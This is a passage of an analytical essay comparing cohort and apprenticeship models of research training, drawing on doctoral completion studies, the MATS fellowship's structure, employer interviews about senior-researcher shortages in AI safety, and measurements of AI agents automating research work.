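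EPSRC declined to comment, and its critics had a fair complaint about openness. The scores are less damaging to cohort training than the headline figure makes them seem. If 44 centres were good and 19 were below satisfactory, the other 52 were presumably adequate. Nobody rated ordinary doctorates on the same scale, and quite possibly fewer than 38% of professors would have earned a "good". The scores do show how much centres differed under the same rules. Sutton told Howgego and Jump that it takes "someone passionate to drive a good CDT", and the 2012 review linked success to strong involvement from a team of academics and staff. Although a cohort keeps students from depending entirely on one supervisor, the whole group can end up depending on one director.

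### The Wellcome Trust's comparison

The centres' directors had trouble proving their case. One director, at UCL, pointed out that his students were publishing important papers in their first year, which was uncommon elsewhere. Rodger replied, in effect, that the centres might simply attract the most able applicants. She had tried to collect evidence for the centres and found it "just about impossible to work out what the control group is".

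In the 1990s the Wellcome Trust piloted four-year neuroscience doctorates at UCL, in which students spent a year on broad training before three years of research. The Trust compared students who took a place with those who were offered one but chose a regular programme. Howgego and Jump report that nine years after starting their doctorates, the four-year students had published twice as many papers as those who took three-year courses at UCL or elsewhere.

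This comparison is much better than one between cohort students and everybody else, because the same selectors had chosen both groups. However, the students themselves decided whether to accept. Some of those who declined may have had a particular supervisor waiting for them, which would probably have helped them publish. Others may have been less committed to a scientific career and wanted to finish a year sooner. Suppose eight in ten of the cohort students stayed in research but only four in ten of the others did, and everyone who stayed published ten papers while everyone who left published none. The cohort students would average eight papers and the others four, even though the training had made nobody more productive.

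The extra funded year complicates the result. Nine years after starting, students on the four-year course had spent five years in which they could publish after their doctorates, while those on three-year courses had spent six. On timing alone the cohort students should have been slightly behind, which makes their lead more impressive. But the extra year was also part of what they received. If Wellcome had given the other students a year of broad training and left them to work alone, they might have published more too. The comparison tests the cohort, courses, late choice of supervisor and money together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

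The groups were probably tiny as well. Wellcome's programmes usually admitted about five students a year, and even fewer must have turned down a place, so one or two prolific scientists could have doubled an average. The result is also reported second-hand, in Howgego and Jump's article, and Wellcome does not mention it in the published summary of its later review of biomedical doctorates. According to that summary, students from Wellcome's cohort programmes stay in research at higher rates than the national average. This is encouraging, but the comparison is subject to the selection effect that the UCL comparison had partly removed. The summary also records consistent concerns about pressure to publish, lack of support and poor mental health, so cohorts evidently do not solve those problems.

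The UCL result is the most direct evidence here for cohort training and justifies moderate confidence that the package helped. EPSRC was in a position to test the package on thousands of students, but in 2012 it had no plans to record what centre students published or where they went to work, and Rodger doubted that enough people turned down places to make a comparison group.

### How MATS combines the two

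The MATS programme that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 shows how an apprenticeship can fit inside a cohort. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants first apply to one or more of seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who progress then apply to as many streams within those tracks as they like. MATS contacts referees, and some streams may also require interviews, coding tests or other trial work. Applicants and streams then rank each other, and a matching process uses both rankings to produce a single offer. Offers go out in early to mid-November, about two months after applications close.

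A fellow normally works 40 hours a week in Berkeley or London. MATS pays $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and provides up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. The mentor meets the fellow for at least an hour a week and answers messages in between. Streams otherwise differ a great deal. In one cybersecurity stream, the mentors set the project's direction and leave the tactics to fellows. Demski talks through possible topics with fellows and aims to settle on one by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, it is not uncommon for fellows to spend two or three hours a week with a mentor, and they spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

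Research managers do work that would otherwise fall to a professor or not get done. MATS (2026) lists regular check-ins, help with stalled projects and conference submissions, comments on research plans, and career advice. Research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week. If a research manager deals with a slipping deadline before the mentor and fellow meet, the mentor can spend the meeting on the research.

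The summer 2026 MATS cohort had 120 fellows, who shared offices, meals and, in many cases, housing. The programme includes workshops on different parts of the research process, seminars on technical safety and governance, and weekly short talks in which fellows describe their interests. On some projects the fellows also meet daily without a mentor. Each fellow traditionally submits a research plan midway through, and they all present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS has no equivalent of the British centres' assessed courses, and it warns applicants who want structured coursework or a credential that the programme may not suit them.

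Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and final presentation. It accepts about 80% of those who apply, and about three-quarters of all fellows continue. The three-month fellowship therefore lasts nine to fifteen months for most people, and MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. MATS expects fellows to work with a high degree of autonomy during the extension.

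This is an apprenticeship in the respects that matter most, because the mentor sets or agrees on the topic, judges the work and has a large say in whether the fellow continues. The cohort adds peers, practical help and, through the blind review, a check on the mentor's opinion. It still needs mentors, and MATS had about 100 of them for its 120 fellows in summer 2026.

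## The case that experienced researchers are the real shortage

Supporters of apprenticeship and of cohorts disagree about how to teach beginners. A third view is that the field already has more beginners than it can supervise or employ, and should focus on producing or recruiting senior researchers instead.

Suppose a research organisation has four senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors, and all twelve junior places are full. Another hundred applicants might let it choose slightly better juniors, but it cannot take a thirteenth without supervision getting worse for everyone. A fifth senior researcher would do their own research and supervise three more juniors. If most of the field is in this position, a programme that produces one senior researcher does more good than one that produces several beginners, however well trained.

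### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. MATS chose the organisations from its knowledge of the field and aimed for a mix of AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. The interviews were mainly about technical work, and fewer covered governance.

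Teichman traces the shortage of jobs for beginners to the shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality falls, so an organisation with money to hire may have nobody to supervise a recruit. It therefore looks for people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute at once. A bad hire wastes scarce supervision as well as salary, so managers want strong evidence about each candidate. They learn less from degrees, interviews and even publications than from having worked with the person, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. A capable beginner whom nobody in the field knows will therefore struggle to get hired, even while organisations complain that they cannot find staff.

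Some larger organisations were exceptions. They had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring, so a larger supply of senior people would not have helped them.

Teichman sorts people into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and carry out ideas within an established research agenda. Connectors create new research paradigms. Amplifiers support other people's work, for example by managing projects across organisations or turning technical findings into policy. Technical employers in late 2025 mostly wanted Iterators, although most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the day-to-day experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing. The types describe kinds of work rather than seniority, so an Iterator can have twenty years' experience. But a beginner can more plausibly become an Iterator in a few months than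 either of the other types, so the employers' preference counts somewhat against the idea that the field has too many beginners.

MATS Research calls the study a synthesis of "interview impressions", and it rarely reports how many interviewees said a given thing. Teichman did all the interviews and analysis alone. Employers in most industries say they can't find experienced staff, and sometimes they mean that they can't find them at the salary on offer. The finding that the field struggles to absorb beginners is more credible because MATS trains beginners and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. MATS has more to gain from the finding that fellowships are a good way to observe candidates, and the post ends with an appeal for donations. When a reader asked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, the reply was that MATS had not expressly checked, but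 that they seemed "directionally correct".

### What the published evidence covers

Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, comes to much the same conclusion, that technical research has plenty of young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. It draws on about three years of posts about hiring and training, collected in late April 2026, and on conversations with people in the field. Żurek still thinks new training programmes would be useful if they aim at more senior people or fill particular gaps. Research managers are especially hard to find. A good manager need not be a great researcher, so some people who plan to do research might achieve more by managing it.

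The review adds less independent support than it seems to. Its evidence for a shortage of mentors comes mainly from Teichman's interviews, with some confirmation from BlueDot's research, and Żurek warns that most of the post draws heavily on material from MATS and Ryan Kidd.

Much of the data needed to settle the question is missing. Żurek found almost nothing public about what governance organisations need, too little data on the supply of leaders, and no reliable count of the people working full time on AI safety in 2026. The last good estimate was from 2023. Without a current count, nobody can say how many of this year's 2,000 or more fellows the field can employ. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but this is limited evidence against a glut because the programme is small. Even if the same were true of all 631 people MATS has ever taken,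 that would be about 500 people over nearly five years. For 80% of 2,000 fellows to do as well, the field would need room for 1,600 people from a single year, or fewer if some of them take more than one fellowship.

Żurek finds that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which the third view does not easily explain. If a lack of supervisors were the only constraint, fellowships would presumably fill every place (and it is not clear that MATS, for one, is short of mentors). Either too few applicants are good enough, or selectors fail to recognise some who are. Selection errors are at least part of the reason, because the largest programmes receive thousands of applications per cohort and can spend very little time on each. Żurek also notes that even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with later job performance.

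### When AI runs the experiments

Beginners have traditionally worked for their mentors in return for supervision. A mentor describes an experiment, the fellow spends a week writing and running the code, and the mentor judges the result. If an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) can write and run the code in an afternoon, the mentor gains less from the fellow. Agents also produce more results that somebody has to judge. On this argument, demand should shift from people who carry out experiments to people who can choose them and tell whether the results are right.

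Teichman's interviewees thought the shift had begun. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got far more out of agents than juniors did, because they noticed badly designed code and corrected it. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent wrote, and the resulting messy code had to be rewritten. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

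AI has improved a great deal since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, about two-thirds of a MATS fellow's working week. The human in this comparison resembles a fellow in the first week more than an experienced member of the team. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do with little knowledge of the project.

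OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, its staff set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Models are weaker at that kind of judgement, but they are catching up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of METR's harder tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the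 bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

That much progress in a year is a problem for anyone who wants to train senior researchers slowly. If agents acquire good research judgement before today's trainees do, the field will have spent years teaching a skill that is no longer scarce. AI progress is therefore a stronger reason to recruit people who already have judgement than to start new programmes to develop it.

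The pace may also be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

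Agents do much worse on AI companies' everyday work than on METR's tasks. In OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with extrapolations from METR's measurements. The extrapolated length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time is 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. Real research tasks are messy, and doing them well depends on knowing the codebase, what has already failed and what colleagues want. A junior researcher can learn a good deal of this in a few months, so the junior researcher's job has probably not disappeared yet.

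An organisation whose researchers work faster with AI could run more experiments instead of employing fewer people. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Juniors also cost little compared with heavy use of agents. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, slightly more than a MATS fellow's stipend and maximum computing allowance for a whole month.

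The companies are also still taking beginners. OpenAI started its pilot safety fellowship eight days after announcing the research intern. But a fellowship is temporary, and a company may offer one mainly to see who is worth hiring.

### Beginners as the next seniors

An organisation that takes no beginners because it has too few senior alignment researchers contributes to a shortage of them in ten years' time. Its decision may still be sensible for the organisation itself, since a richer employer can hire away a junior after the organisation has supervised them for two years. But if every organisation leaves the training to others, the number of senior researchers will fall. This is a good argument for funding training centrally, as fellowship funders do.

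The argument works only if enough beginners stay and become mentors in time. Someone who starts in 2026 and needs five years to become senior will be ready in 2031, three years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. People who expect AI research to be largely automated by then will see much less value in that person's later career than people who expect automation to take decades.

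Beginners also need the right practice. The engineers who can spot an agent's bad code presumably learned to do so by writing and repairing a lot of code. If agents now do that work, juniors will have to learn the same judgement some other way. Perhaps they can check agents' work beside a senior person who shows them what they missed, but that takes more of the senior person's time.

### Fellowships as extended job trials

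A fellowship could be worth running even if the fellows learned nothing, because it lets employers see them work. Teichman's interviewees valued fellowships partly for this reason and wanted them to provide more information about the fellows. One proposal was for mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers would trust this more than an ordinary academic reference, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some organisations suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others found even three months too short to show who was independent.

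These trials help only if a mentor's opinion predicts how someone will work later, under less supervision or on a different problem. MATS Research offers no data on that. Even accurate evaluations would mostly help the organisation with twelve junior places choose the right twelve people. They would lead to more hiring where managers leave posts empty for fear of choosing badly, or where a trial reveals someone who needs very little supervision. The interviews suggest that both happen, but don't show how often. Someone senior also has to watch the candidates, so running more trials uses some of the senior time they are meant to save.

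### Recruiting from other fields

The quickest way to get experienced people is to hire them from other fields, and computer security and governance are obvious choices. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half the jobs at AI companies on one specialist job board required information security skills, yet very few programmes train people for AI security. On governance, Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates do not understand how governments work, and that people learn this only by working in one. A former official already has that experience but needs to learn about AI.

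Research is harder to judge, because it is unclear how much of an experienced scientist's judgement carries over to a new field. Collins's laser builders are an encouraging example, since most of them needed only visits and calls to someone with a working laser to get their own working. Similarly, an experienced machine-learning researcher might need just a few weeks beside an alignment researcher to start choosing good problems, but could not be much use as an alignment mentor on the first day. If choosing alignment problems requires quite different judgement, these recruits will need nearly as much supervision as beginners while earning much higher salaries.

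Experienced people also have to want the job, and employers have to want to hire them. Żurek describes a market for senior operations staff that mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means committed to the field's aims, and thinks most other roles involve a similar trade-off. A grantmaker told Żurek that hiring a committed young person and giving them time to learn was usually a better bet than hiring an experienced outsider. The grantmaker had also started young, which may have influenced this view. Some employers may not be searching thoroughly for experienced people. Żurek wrote that almost no groups outside AI safety had experience of building a field, and a reader replied that the environmental movement had been doing it for well over a century.

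Several organisations, including Successif and High Impact Professionals, give career advice to experienced people or run events for them, and Anthropic offers a paid residency for established technical leaders. Żurek knows of nothing that does this on a large scale. University groups reach many students cheaply, and Kairos, which supports them, had only three employees until shortly before the review. But students can spend a year finding out whether they like a subject without giving anything up. Someone with fifteen years in another profession usually needs a salary, a chance to do real work and some assurance of a job at the end.

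## Do cohort structures help people finish?

If cohorts let peers help a student who is stuck, and prevent false starts by having students choose a topic late, then students in cohorts should give up less often and finish sooner. Most studies that test this cover the humanities and social sciences, where doctorates take a long time and many students leave without one.

### A new first year in Stockholm

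The most direct test comes from the political science department at Stockholm University. Until 2009, each new doctoral student had an individual supervisor. The department then replaced individual supervision in the first year with group meetings, in which two to four supervisors advised three to seven new students. Each student still had a separate project. Educational researchers call this collective supervision. The doctorate already included more than a year of shared courses, so the reform mainly added shared supervision.

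The department hoped that students would learn from one another, and it also wanted to solve two practical problems. Students sometimes got conflicting advice from their supervisors and the teachers of their first-year courses. Students who had committed early to a topic and supervisor also sometimes had to change both later, which earlier research had linked to long delays.

In *Should first-year doctoral students be supervised collectively or individually?*, Agné and Mörkenstam (2018) followed 145 students whom one department admitted between 1991 and 2014. Those who finished after collective supervision took an average of 57 months from admission to the public defence of the thesis, compared with 92 months for those who finished after individual supervision.

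They also ran a Cox regression. For each month after admission, it compared students who had not yet finished and estimated how their chance of finishing that month depended on the type of supervision, how early funding began, whether they belonged to a larger research project, their sex, and their year of admission. Collective supervision had a coefficient of 1.40, and chance alone would rarely produce one so large (p = 0.009).

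### Eight finishers

The gap between 57 and 92 months greatly exaggerates the difference between the two systems. The study closed on 31 December 2016, so a student who entered in autumn 2009 had at most about 87 months to finish. No finisher counted under the new system could have taken as long as the average finisher under the old one, while a student who entered in 1991 could take 25 years and still be counted, raising the old system's average.

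By the closing date, 94 of the 145 students had finished, but only eight of those 94 had received collective supervision. Six yearly groups of three to seven students would total 18 to 42 people, so at least ten members of the new groups had not finished and are missing from the 57-month average. Students who entered in 2013 or 2014 still had funded time left. The eight who finished were probably among the fastest in their groups, which would make 57 months too low for the new system as a whole.

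Agné and Mörkenstam also estimated that collective supervision saved 28 months, after controlling for funding and research projects. This estimate uses only the 94 finishers and has the same fault. Its table may also contain a copying error, since three of the four significance levels match those in the Cox table to the third decimal place, and two such different models are very unlikely to produce such similar values.

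The Cox regression handles right-censoring properly, because it counts students who are still writing as unfinished only for the months in which they were observed. Agné and Mörkenstam seem to have understated their result. They read the coefficient of 1.40 as meaning that a student was 140% more likely to finish in a given month, or 2.4 times as likely. But the coefficients are evidently logarithms, since two are negative and a ratio of two rates cannot be. The ratio is therefore *e* to the power 1.40, or about 4.1. If 2% of the remaining students would have finished in a given month under individual supervision, about 8% would do so after collective supervision.

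One year of group meetings is unlikely to have such a large effect three or four years later. The estimate is also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval implied by the significance level is roughly 1.4 to 12 times, so the data are compatible with either a modest or an enormous benefit.

Other changes in Sweden could account for some of the difference. Before 1998 the department could admit students without funding, and many early entrants apparently never meant to submit a thesis. Swedish universities cannot expel such students, so they stay in the data as unfinished for decades. The regression controls for funding and for a steady trend, which cannot capture a sudden change. In the mid-2000s labour law began to limit how long people could hold temporary university jobs without finishing a doctorate. Competition for academic posts was also growing, as the number of people in Sweden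 with a social science doctorate doubled between 1998 and 2008.

Agné and Mörkenstam acknowledge these rival explanations and reply that the changes came well before 2009. That timing supports their case, though people can take years to change their habits after a law changes. A more convincing test, which the study does not include, would compare students from the last few intakes before the reform with those from the first few after it, at the same number of months from entry. All of them had full funding from the first day, and most would have faced similar job prospects.

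Both researchers disclose in a note that they had directed the programme, one from 2000 to 2009 and the other from 2013 to 2017. They knew the records well, but they had some reason to hope that the reform had worked. The study is modest evidence that collective supervision helps people finish, but almost no evidence of how large the effect is.

### What $80 million bought

A much larger experiment took place in the United States, where by the late 1980s a humanities doctorate typically took about nine years. Even in some of the most respected programmes, more than half of the students left without one. In response, the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation's Graduate Education Initiative gave over $80 million between 1991 and 2000 to 51 departments in the humanities and related social sciences at ten leading universities. Each department drew up its own plan to get more students to finish, and sooner.

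Ehrenberg, Jakubson and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Black Box of Doctoral Education*, estimated the initiative's effect by comparing how student outcomes changed in the Mellon departments and in 50 others over the same years, before and after it began. The gains were small for an initiative that spent more than $1.5 million per department. Completion rose by perhaps 2 to 4 percentage points more in the Mellon departments, and the average time to a degree fell by six or seven weeks.

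The comparison is good but not perfect, because the money was not assigned at random and the comparison departments were chosen after the initiative had started. Some of those departments may also have copied the reforms, which would make the initiative look less effective than it was.

To find out why the effect was so small, Ehrenberg and colleagues used a survey of 13,552 former students from both groups of departments. They combined the answers into scores for different features of a programme, then estimated whether the initiative had changed each feature and whether students were more likely to finish where the score was higher. The last two columns below show the effect of a one-unit rise in a score, about one standard deviation.

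| Feature of the programme | Did the initiative change it? | Left by year 7 (percentage points) | Graduated by year 8 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required seminars and workshops | Yes, more of them | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Work expected over the summer | Yes, more of it | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Clear rules and checks on progress | Yes, clearer | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| Relations among students and staff | No clear change | −0.6 | +1.0 |
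| Financial support | No clear change | −2.3 | +2.7 |
| Advising | No clear change | −5.1 | +4.1 |

Only advising, financial support and clear rules on leaving had effects large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. So the initiative changed seminars the most, but seminars had no detectable effect on whether students finished. They included dissertation-writing workshops and sessions where students presented unfinished work to one another, which is close to what supporters of cohort training recommend. Departments may have added seminars because their students were already getting stuck, which would hide a benefit. Even so, the result counts against the idea that bringing students together to talk about their theses is enough to get the theses written.

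Departments' messages about finishing also mattered. The estimates imply that if every student in a department reported that it stressed finishing as quickly as possible, about 8 percentage points more would graduate by year 8 than in a department where nobody recalled a clear message. If the department instead urged students to polish the thesis or publish first, even if that delayed them, nearly 11 points fewer would graduate by then. Ehrenberg and colleagues concluded that the initiative worked mainly by making expectations clearer and encouraging students to finish promptly, though each of these accounts for only about half a percentage point.

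Groen, Jakubson and colleagues (2006), in *Program Design and Student Outcomes in Graduate Education*, attribute part of the effect to smaller intakes, better financial support and stronger students. The table shows no clear change in financial support, but the support score depends almost entirely on whether new students were offered at least two years' funding. It would miss extra money for the years students spend writing.

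Smaller intakes can make the completion rate a misleading target. Suppose a department used to admit 20 students and ten finished, but it now admits 12 stronger students and gives each more money. If seven finish, the completion rate has risen from 50% to 58%, but the department is producing three fewer researchers. Some of the improvement would also come from admitting stronger students. A field that wants more researchers would be worse off unless the seven were much better trained or the savings paid for training elsewhere.

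### Two reforms in Florence

The European University Institute (EUI), a graduate school in Florence, achieved larger gains. Geven, Skopek and Triventi (2018), in *How to increase PhD completion rates?*, studied 30 intakes of its doctoral students and two reforms to the programme's structure. The first reform raised the share of students who finished on time by 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the measure. The second raised completion by 9 to 20 points. Each also reduced dropout by 7 points.

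A companion study by Skopek, Triventi and Blossfeld (2020), *How do institutional factors shape PhD completion rates?*, dates the reforms to 1989 and 2000. According to EUI (2009), the institute's statistics had shown that a student's chances of finishing fell sharply after five years. In 2002 the institute restructured the first-year curriculum and appointed its first dean of studies. Its president also made it a priority to offer a fourth-year grant to every student on track. These measures cannot explain the effect of the first reform, which came more than a decade earlier.

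History students at EUI must have written a quarter of the thesis to enter the third year, and two-thirds to enter the fourth and receive the first instalment of the grant, according to a guide from EUI. Students and supervisors therefore find out about delays well before the money runs out. An apprentice could work under the same rules without belonging to a cohort.

Geven and colleagues used an interrupted time series to test whether results jumped when the reform began or merely continued an existing trend. Suppose the share of students finishing on time rose by one point a year, from 41% to 50% over ten intakes, and 63% of the first intake after a reform finished on time. If the trend had continued without the reform, 51% would have finished on time, so the estimated effect of the reform is 12 points. Comparing 63% with the earlier average of 45.5% would give 17.5 points, because that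 comparison ignores the trend.

This makes a causal explanation much more plausible, because slow changes, such as a growing expectation that students should finish on time, are already part of the trend. The method cannot rule out the effect of another change in the same year, such as a sudden rise in applicant quality, but coincidence is less likely to explain two jumps, eleven years apart, than one. The Stockholm study also covered many years before its reform, but it had only eight finishers afterwards.

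The gains in Florence are several times those of the Mellon initiative, perhaps partly because the two evaluations measured different things. A student who finishes in the fifth year instead of the sixth may raise the share finishing on time, but not the share who ever finish. The fall in dropout suggests that the reforms also kept some students who would otherwise have left. The Florence gains may also be larger because a single school can make its grants depend on meeting deadlines, whereas each Mellon department made its own plan. Skopek and colleagues point to the density of supervision and support, clear deadlines and funding that lasts long enough as the conditions behind the institute's long-term improvement.

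### Structure on paper in Germany

In principle, the university rather than one professor selects the students for Germany's newer "structured" doctorates, and it provides courses, a written supervision agreement and a time limit. The share of doctoral candidates on such programmes rose from 8% in the 2013 national report to 23% in the 2017 report. The rest mostly follow the traditional individual route.

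Lachmann, Martius and colleagues, in *Regulations and practices of structured doctoral education in the life sciences* (2020), compared the rules of more than 90 structured programmes with what recent graduates had experienced. Half of the graduates whose programme required a formal application did not report making one. About a third of those whose programme required a supervision agreement said they had none. Some may have forgotten, since they had started four or five years earlier. Supervision agreements are supposed to distinguish structured programmes, but they were nearly as common outside them, reported by 53% of graduates from the individual route and 64% from structured programmes.

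*Structured Diversity* (Ambrasat and Tesch, 2017) also found that the traditional routes already gave students a good deal of structure. Structured programmes added courses and more contact with supervisors, but some types of candidate gained more than others.

The structured programmes that Lachmann and colleagues studied provided more shared teaching than the individual route. About 54% of their graduates had taken a course in career development, compared with 15% from the individual route, and 67% had taken one in scientific writing, compared with 39%. The typical graduate of a structured programme went to a journal club or something similar every month, while the typical graduate of the individual route never did. Yet graduates of structured programmes finished less than half a year sooner on average, and both groups took over four years on average, although nearly all the programmes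 set a limit of three or four.

Even that small saving is partly due to the mix of subjects. Medical candidates in Germany often begin a doctorate while they are still students and cannot receive it until they qualify, so their doctorates take a long time. Few of them join structured programmes. Among bioscientists alone, the programmes saved only a little time. The survey covered only people who had finished, so it cannot show whether the programmes reduced dropout.

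*Back out or hang on?* (Jaksztat, Neugebauer and Brandt, 2021) provides some evidence on whether cohorts help people finish. It followed 1,226 people who took a first degree in Germany in 2005 and went on to start a doctorate. By the last interview, 71% had finished, 13% had dropped out and the rest were still working on it. In any given month, students who exchanged ideas with other doctoral students dropped out at 60% of the rate of those who did not, after allowing for grades, subject and several other differences, but they did not finish any faster. Students in close contact with a supervisor dropped out at 53% of the usual rate and finished at 119% of the usual rate.

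These are correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a student who has half decided to leave may stop talking to colleagues. Most participants were also looking back on their contacts after their doctorate had ended, and those who had given up might remember them less warmly. The pattern is still plausible, because other students can offer support through a hard year but usually can't advise on the thesis itself, such as which chapter to cut.

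### Money, deadlines and company

Cohort programmes usually also have better funding, stricter deadlines and clearer rules, each of which could raise completion rates on its own. The Wellcome comparison at UCL could not separate the effects of these features from the effect of the cohort.

Funding has the most consistent evidence of helping students finish. In Stockholm, no student without funding had defended a thesis. Students funded from the first day took 83 months on average to finish, while those whose funding began later took 105. In the Mellon survey, better financial support reduced dropout most in the first three years. German scholarship holders dropped out at 39% of the rate of other students, but funders had picked them for their ability, so the money explains only part of the difference.

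Deadlines and clear rules also seem to help students finish. The Mellon departments that made expectations clearer lost slightly fewer students, and the improvements in Florence are hard to explain without rules of some kind. But a student under pressure to finish has less time to improve the work and a reason to avoid risky questions. Agné and Mörkenstam warn that where most students already finish on time, a department might do better to encourage more demanding projects than to shorten the doctorate further.

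The evidence for the cohort itself is more mixed. In two large sources, good supervision mattered more clearly than contact with peers, which fits the case for apprenticeship. Seminars had no measurable effect in the Mellon departments, and German bioscientists who received much more teaching finished only slightly sooner. But German students who talked to their peers were less likely to drop out, and the Stockholm result also favours cohorts. The Stockholm evidence has faults, but it is useful here because the reform brought no new money. If the reform's effect is real, it should be due to something in the new first year, although that could be the later choice of supervisor rather than the company of other students.

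Cohorts probably help a few more people finish, mainly by keeping them from leaving. A university that wants a larger effect should start with secure funding, good advising and deadlines for drafts. A cohort may make deadlines easier to enforce, because a professor can quietly give a lone apprentice another year but will find that harder when nine other students have met the deadline.

A proper test would give all new students the same funding and deadlines, then randomly assign them to individual or collective supervision for the first year. With intakes as small as Stockholm's, the test would need many departments. Alignment programmes would probably not see the same results. German students in mathematics and the natural sciences dropped out at only about a third of the rate of humanities students, so a programme in a technical subject has fewer dropouts to prevent.

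### Why a fellowship should count something else

The German students who dropped out did so after 32 months on average, so completion is a poor way to judge a three-month fellowship. A cohort also has little left to improve, because fellows at a programme such as MATS begin with what seems to help doctoral students most: a stipend that lasts to the end, regular meetings with a mentor and a fixed date for presenting their work.

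Programs have far more room to improve how many graduates stay in the field than how many fellows finish. Suppose 100 fellows start, 96 finish and 60 are working on alignment three years later. Getting the other four to finish would add at most four researchers, while keeping half of the 36 who finished and then left the field would add 18.

A fellowship also gives no degree, so finishing it matters only for what the fellow learns, produces or does next. Completion rates count a fellow who leaves in week ten for a research job at a safety organisation as a dropout, even though the programme has achieved its aim, and one who stays all twelve weeks and then returns to an unrelated job as a success. Completion is more informative for alignment doctorates, and perhaps for the extensions many MATS fellows do, because people work with less direction and have longer to get stuck.

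However, retention takes years to measure, and comparing last spring's fellows with those from 2022 would repeat the mistake in Stockholm's averages. A programme that changes its structure now may have to wait until 2030 to judge fairly how the change affected retention.

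## Which structure produces independent researchers?

Retention cannot show whether a programme produces independent researchers, because a fellow who is still in the field three years later may be carrying out somebody else's ideas. Most of the evidence on independence comes from academic science, where publications show who worked on what, and with whom.

### Signs of independence

The most direct sign of a student's independence is a topic different from the supervisor's. In *Research independence*, Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024) compared the abstracts of 42,630 French science and engineering theses with those of the supervisors' papers, and considered students more independent the less the texts resembled each other. But a different topic doesn't show who chose it. A supervisor who wants to enter an unfamiliar area may send a student there first, because the student then bears the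 risk. A student can also show a good deal of independence without changing the subject, by finding a serious flaw in the supervisor's method.

Counting papers written without the advisor is simpler, but it misses help that never leads to a joint paper, such as a conversation that saves a failing project. Authorship customs also differ between fields. If the head of a laboratory is listed as an author on all its papers, a student there can do most of the thinking and still have no papers without the advisor.

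Winning a grant shows that outsiders trust a researcher with a project. This is evidence of what Patsali and colleagues call organisational independence, or freedom from control by someone more senior. They distinguish it from cognitive independence, which means setting one's own research agenda. The main funders accept only about 10 to 20% of applications, so many independent researchers have no grant. In alignment, measuring independence by grants would also miss people at AI companies, who may set a research direction without applying for a grant.

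### How far to move from a mentor's topics

In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues examined topics and joint papers together, using about half a million mentorship records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. The records involved 80,000 scientists who had each published at least 20 papers between 1960 and 2021.

For each pair, they collected everything the mentor or mentee had published and linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both, since papers cited together usually concern similar things. An algorithm then looked for clusters of papers with many links to one another and few to the rest. Each cluster of at least ten papers counted as a topic.

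A topic was new if only the mentee had published on it. A mentor's topic was primary if it took up a larger share of the mentor's papers than the median topic did, and secondary otherwise. For example, if a chemist has written 50 papers on catalysts, 30 on polymers, 12 on batteries and 8 on dyes, then catalysts and polymers are primary, and batteries and dyes are secondary. A former student who works on polymers, batteries and two topics the chemist never published on has a new-topic share of one half.

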